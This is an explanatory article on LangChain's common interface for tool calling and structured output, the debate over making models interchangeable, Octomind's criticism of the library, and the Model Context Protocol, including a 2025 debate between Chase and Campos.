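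LangChain has since standardised some request settings. The 2025 example gave Claude a reasoning budget of 5,000 tokens and set OpenAI's reasoning effort to "low". Developers can now use one setting, reasoning_effort, with six LangChain integrations, although the available levels vary by model. Other settings remain specific to one provider. According to its *Changelog*, LangChain added a field for such settings to tools in December 2025, so a developer can attach an Anthropic-only option to an otherwise ordinary tool.

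bind_tools() and tool_calls are still in the documentation in late 2026, but parts of the common format have changed. Applications can show a tool call while the model is still writing it, and in 2026 LangChain changed the events it sends for this. Each event now carries only the new part of the arguments, where earlier versions repeated everything so far. LangChain told developers to upgrade the programs that read these events before they upgraded the server, because older ones could stop updating.

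### Structured output in LangChain 1.0

Version 1.0 has a new standard function for building agents, create_agent(). A developer who wants the agent to finish with structured output also gives the function a schema. Earlier versions made an extra model call to produce this output, but version 1.0 produces it within the agent's main loop, which is faster and cheaper.

LangChain has two ways to get structured output. With ProviderStrategy, the provider enforces the schema. With ToolStrategy, LangChain presents the schema to the model as an artificial tool, much as with_structured_output() did in 2024. LangChain's *Structured output* calls enforcement by the provider the most reliable method when available. If the developer supplies only a schema written as a Python class, LangChain chooses ProviderStrategy for models that support it and ToolStrategy for the rest.

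Since November 2025, LangChain has made that choice by looking up each model's features in a profile. The profiles are based largely on the open-source project models.dev. A profile can be missing or out of date, so developers can correct it.

Version 1.0 also dropped the option of asking for a format in the prompt alone, which is how LangChain's first agents worked in 2022. The LangChain migration guide explains that this approach "has not proven to be particularly reliable".

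ToolStrategy can still produce output that breaks the schema. By default, LangChain then sends the error back to the model and prompts it to try again. In an example from LangChain's *Structured output*, the schema requires a rating from 1 to 5, but the model returns 10 for the review "Amazing product, 10/10!" LangChain sends back an error with the maximum of 5, and the model changes the rating to 5.

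That is a sensible conversion, but the check would also have accepted a 1. In another example, a message says that John Doe is organising a conference on 15 March, and the schema allows either a person's contact details or the details of an event. The model returns both. After LangChain prompts it to return only one, it keeps John Doe's details and drops the conference, so the final output fits the schema but loses half the information. Developers can write their own error messages, limit retries to certain errors or turn retries off.

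When a model refuses a request, ProviderStrategy raises an error, while ToolStrategy ends the run with no structured result. Because LangChain may choose the strategy automatically, a developer who changes models can unintentionally change what happens after a refusal. Developers can now add LangChain's ModelRefusalMiddleware to make both strategies raise the same error.

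## How far can a standard make models and tools interchangeable?

LangChain's interface lets a developer change models by editing one line, and Chase has argued since 2023 that developers need this freedom. He told Latent Space that year that no single model would be best for everything, that cheaper models would keep coming out, and that developers didn't want to be stuck with one model when a better one appeared.

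One of Chase's examples was extracting data from documents. This is simpler than deciding which tool an agent should call next, but a company may need to do it for thousands of documents, which quickly gets expensive. A cheaper model could do the extraction while a stronger one ran the agent. Chase also disliked the idea of a complex system relying on OpenAI for every part.

The podcast's co-host swyx wasn't sure why someone building an application would use five vendors when one would do. Chase replied that having more options would bring prices down. He had already said that OpenAI was by far the easiest place to start and that he would start there himself, so he is mainly arguing for being able to leave a provider later.

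Chase (2025) called this "model neutrality" in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* and listed it among the main benefits of the company's products.

### LangChain's commercial interest

LangChain doesn't sell a language model of its own, and its original library is free. Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* that the company's revenue comes from LangSmith, a suite of products for building, testing and monitoring agents. LangSmith works with any model and doesn't require LangChain's library.

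In November 2026 LangChain raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, up from $1.25 billion a year earlier. The money will go into LangSmith, according to *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026). Chase said at the time that every company should be free to choose the best models for its needs.

LangChain gains if customers agree with him, because a company that uses several providers has more reason to buy a separate product for comparing and monitoring them than a company that uses only one. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has a stake in LangChain through its growth fund CapitalG, even though LangChain promises not to favour any model provider.

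Still, some developers want to use several models without LangChain. Octomind, a software-testing company that dropped the library in 2024, runs its agents on more than one model.

### What changes along with the model

In a 2023 interview with Latent Space, Chase conceded that "prompts don't really transfer." He also said developers had always been able to swap one model for another in LangChain, if they ignored the prompting issues.

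In the same interview, Chase agreed with a critic that prompts and data were the hard parts of building an application, and that connecting the pieces was a small share of the work. Models can also respond very differently to the same prompting. In LangChain's 2024 tests, worked examples helped Claude far more than they helped OpenAI's models.

By 2026 Chase had added a second limit. He told Sequoia Capital that providers train their models on different tools. He thought OpenAI trained heavily on Bash, a language for typing commands to a computer, while Anthropic had specific tools for editing files. Suppose a coding agent has to change a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. It could use either of these calls:

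```
name:       bash
arguments:  {"command": "sed -i 's/timeout = 30/timeout = 60/' config.py"}

name:       edit_file
arguments:  {"path": "config.py",
             "old_text": "timeout = 30",
             "new_text": "timeout = 60"}
```

LangChain can describe both tools to either company's model, and a call to either tool would make the change. But a model trained on thousands of edits with one kind of tool will probably make fewer mistakes with it. Chase concluded that a harness has to differ slightly from one family of models to another.

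Developers other than a model's maker can still build a good harness for it. Chase pointed to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark whose leaderboard lists the harness as well as the model. Results varied with the harness, and Anthropic's own Claude Code wasn't at the top.

Sometimes the same code doesn't even run. Suppose a support agent has looked up an order, and the developer now wants the model to write a reply without being able to request a refund. The obvious method is to leave out the tools on the second call:

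```
response1 = model.bind_tools(tools).invoke(messages)
response2 = model.invoke(messages)
```

*Tool Using Between LLM Providers*, a developer's post from July 2025, reports that this worked with providers that followed OpenAI's format but raised an error with Anthropic. Once a conversation with Claude had used tools, later requests had to include them, so the developer had to keep the refund tool attached and prevent its use another way. Anthropic may have relaxed this rule since then, so anyone relying on either behaviour in late 2026 should test it first.

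An error like this is easier to notice than a difference in performance. In LangChain's 2025 email test, Llama 3.3 70B had the same tools as the other models but never called the one that sends email. The code was compatible, in that the model received the tools and the program could read its calls. But the models performed very differently, and the developer could only find that out by testing the whole task.

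A common interface makes such tests much less work. A team with 60 test cases can run them on four models without writing four versions of the application. The current model will probably have an advantage, though, because the team has already adjusted its prompts and tools to suit it. A fair trial of a new model includes time to readjust them.

### Do developers need a library for this?

The differences between providers' tool formats may be a small problem. *MCP is a Fad*, a blog post critical of the Model Context Protocol, compares how Google and OpenAI expect developers to describe a tool. Google puts the description inside a list called "functionDeclarations", while OpenAI puts it directly in the list of tools and labels it "function". Both formats mean the same thing, and a programmer could convert one to the other in a few lines of code.

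Many providers have also copied OpenAI's API. Chase told Latent Space in 2023 that "Everyone's API now looks like OpenAI's", and that LangChain's wrapper looked similar. In an early 2025 essay, Latent Space called compatibility with OpenAI's software the previous AI standard and noted that even Gemini and Anthropic advertised it. Anthropic also kept its own format, so Claude can be an exception to the standard and still be available through it.

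LangChain argues in an unsigned 2025 post on message content that these compatibility layers usually lag behind a provider's own features or leave some out. Its example is Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, which other providers offer versions of. OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, arranges tools and replies differently, so a developer who follows OpenAI's format still has to choose which one. But LangChain's interface is also a compatibility layer, so it can lag too, as its content blocks did when version 1.0 came out.

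The objection is mostly right for an application that only needs text and ordinary tool calls from two providers. Chase accepted in 2023 that calling a provider's API directly is cleanest if that is all a developer wants to do. LangChain becomes more useful when an application also depends on reasoning, citations and built-in search from several companies, because somebody has to keep updating the conversions as those features change.

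### Octomind's complaint

A library that hides these differences can also hide things that developers need to see. In *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*, Octomind engineer Fabian Both explained that the company had used LangChain in production for more than a year before removing it in 2024. LangChain had helped while the company's needs were simple, but later the team was spending as much time understanding and debugging it as building features.

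Both compared two programs that translate "hello!" into Italian. The version with OpenAI's package uses one class and one function call, while the LangChain version uses three classes and four function calls, and the reader has to learn what a prompt template, an output parser and a chain are. Both thought the LangChain version added complexity with no visible benefit.

The example is a little unfair because it uses only one provider. Switching to Claude would mean rewriting the first program's request and the line that reads the answer, while most of the LangChain version could stay the same. But Both's more serious complaints were not about the translation example.

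Octomind wanted agents that could start other agents and work with them. It also wanted to change which tools an agent could use while it was running, based on business rules and the model's output. Octomind said LangChain had no way to observe an agent's state from outside, so the team had to scale back its plans. After removing the library, the team could write what it wanted in ordinary code.

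These complaints concern LangChain's ready-made agents more than its common format for tool calls. A developer could keep bind_tools() and write the agent loop by hand. But in 2024 the agents and the format came in the same library, so a team frustrated with one could reasonably drop both.

Chase had answered similar criticism in his 2023 interview. He told Latent Space that LangChain was optimising for building whole applications easily, rather than for calling an API, and that this required some abstractions. He compared the disagreement to the old dispute about ORMs, libraries that let programmers work with a database through ordinary objects instead of writing SQL. Some programmers find them very helpful, while others prefer to write the SQL themselves. Chase thought a standard interface for switching between models was worth having.

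Chase conceded more in his 2025 post on LangChain's first three years, where he recalled a wave of negative feedback from the summer of 2023. The company could fix hidden prompts, outdated documentation and updates that broke existing code. The request for more control was harder to meet, because "we traded power for ease of use". The high-level interfaces that helped people get started made it harder to customise an application for real use.

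LangChain began work that summer on LangGraph, a lower-level library with no hidden prompts, and released it in early 2024. LangChain 1.0 runs on LangGraph and lets developers insert their own code into the agent loop. Chase's post doesn't mention Octomind, but his account supports Both's main criticism, and the redesign addresses it. The redesign also introduced breaking changes, so the company kept the old version available as langchain-classic.

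### A standard for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises a different connection. LangChain's interface connects an application to its model, and MCP connects an application to its tools. In the Boston weather example, an application could use both:

1. The application connects to an MCP server, a program that offers the weather tool, and receives the tool's name, description and schema.
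2. LangChain converts that description into the format that Claude or GPT expects and sends it with the user's question.
3. The model returns a call to get_current_weather with "Boston, MA" as the location.
4. The application passes the call to the MCP server, which runs the function and returns the temperature.
5. The application sends the temperature to the model, which writes the answer.

MCP lets the same weather server work with many applications. If five applications each needed a separate connector for each of 20 sets of tools, developers would have to write 100 connectors. With MCP, each application and each set of tools needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 25 implementations. The model can call tools without MCP, and the application still runs the loop when MCP is used.

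According to Latent Space, MCP became a standard where frameworks such as LangChain hadn't because switching between models was largely a solved problem by late 2024, so MCP's designers could concentrate on giving models access to data and tools. Developers also distrust a standard from a startup that may need to lock them in to survive, while Anthropic seemed too big to care about lock-in. Chase's promise of neutrality faces the same suspicion, since a company that uses LangChain to avoid depending on one model provider can become dependent on LangChain.

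### Chase and Campos on MCP

On 8 March 2025 LangChain published a debate about MCP between Chase and his colleague Nuno Campos, who led work on LangGraph. Chase (2025), in *MCP*, said he had been sceptical at first but now found the protocol useful for adding tools to an agent one doesn't control. For example, someone using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can't rewrite that agent but can use MCP to give it a new tool. Chase expected this to matter most to people who aren't developers.

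Campos thought Chase was underestimating how closely an agent has to fit its tools. He said replacing a bad search tool with a good one would work, but giving Cursor an ability its makers had never thought of usually wouldn't. In nearly all the production agents he had seen, developers had to adapt the instructions, and sometimes the architecture, to the tools.

Chase replied that an agent could be useful without being 99% reliable. He said good MCP servers would come with better tool descriptions than most people would write in a hurry, and could also supply prompts. Campos answered that in LangChain's own tests, models failed to call the right tool about half the time, even in agents designed around those tools. He expected users to demand more as models improved.

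Chase then compared MCP with Zapier, a service that connects applications such as email and spreadsheets. He said nobody will build a polished agent for every small automation job, but people could use MCP to put together their own. Campos said LangChain had offered a library of 500 tools for two years, all written to one interface and compatible with any model, but he rarely saw them in production.

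This is probably the best evidence in the debate, because it comes from a standard that had already been tried. Chase answered that LangChain's tools were for developers, who can write their own, while MCP was for everyone else. He said there was "zero chance" he would use MCP if he were writing an agent himself. His remaining case for MCP is quite narrow, and it is compatible with much of what Campos said about production agents.

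They agreed that MCP was awkward to use. Campos wanted a protocol that was simpler, easier to implement, and stateless, meaning that a server could handle each request without remembering earlier ones. He also wanted a way to make up for the quality lost when people plug arbitrary tools into an agent.

*MCP is a Fad* explains that last problem well. Pliers can pull out a nail, but a hammer is usually better. Someone who publishes pliers as a separate tool can't write "use this only if you don't have a hammer", because they don't know what else is in the toolbox, but a developer who chooses all the tools can. The post predicts that MCP won't stay popular for long, partly because coding agents can now write most small tools on request.

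### MCP since the debate

That prediction looks wrong so far. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level and had more than doubled in a month. The foundation promotes MCP and doesn't give the number of calls in January. Even so, people are clearly using a protocol from Anthropic in its main competitor's product, which is the kind of interchangeability MCP was supposed to provide.

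The protocol has also changed in the direction Campos wanted. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP began as a way for one application, such as Claude Desktop, to communicate with a program on the same computer. Keeping a connection open made sense there, but it is inconvenient for a large online service, where a customer's second request may reach a different server that has no record of the first.

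Since the July 2026 release, each request carries the details needed to process it, so any available server can respond. The release also tightened the rules for authorisation. But other parts of the system now have to keep track of an application's state and handle retries, according to InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026). If a refund request times out, for instance, they have to make sure that a second attempt doesn't pay the customer twice.

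Chase's bet on better models has held up too. The best model in Soni's 2026 test succeeded much more often than the roughly 50% Campos cited, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.

Tools still have to be fitted to agents, and Chase's later comments on this problem are closer to Campos's view. He told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that the prompts in a harness determine whether parts such as MCP and subagents (agents that another agent starts for part of a job) work well together. He said these prompts are hundreds of lines long in some harnesses.
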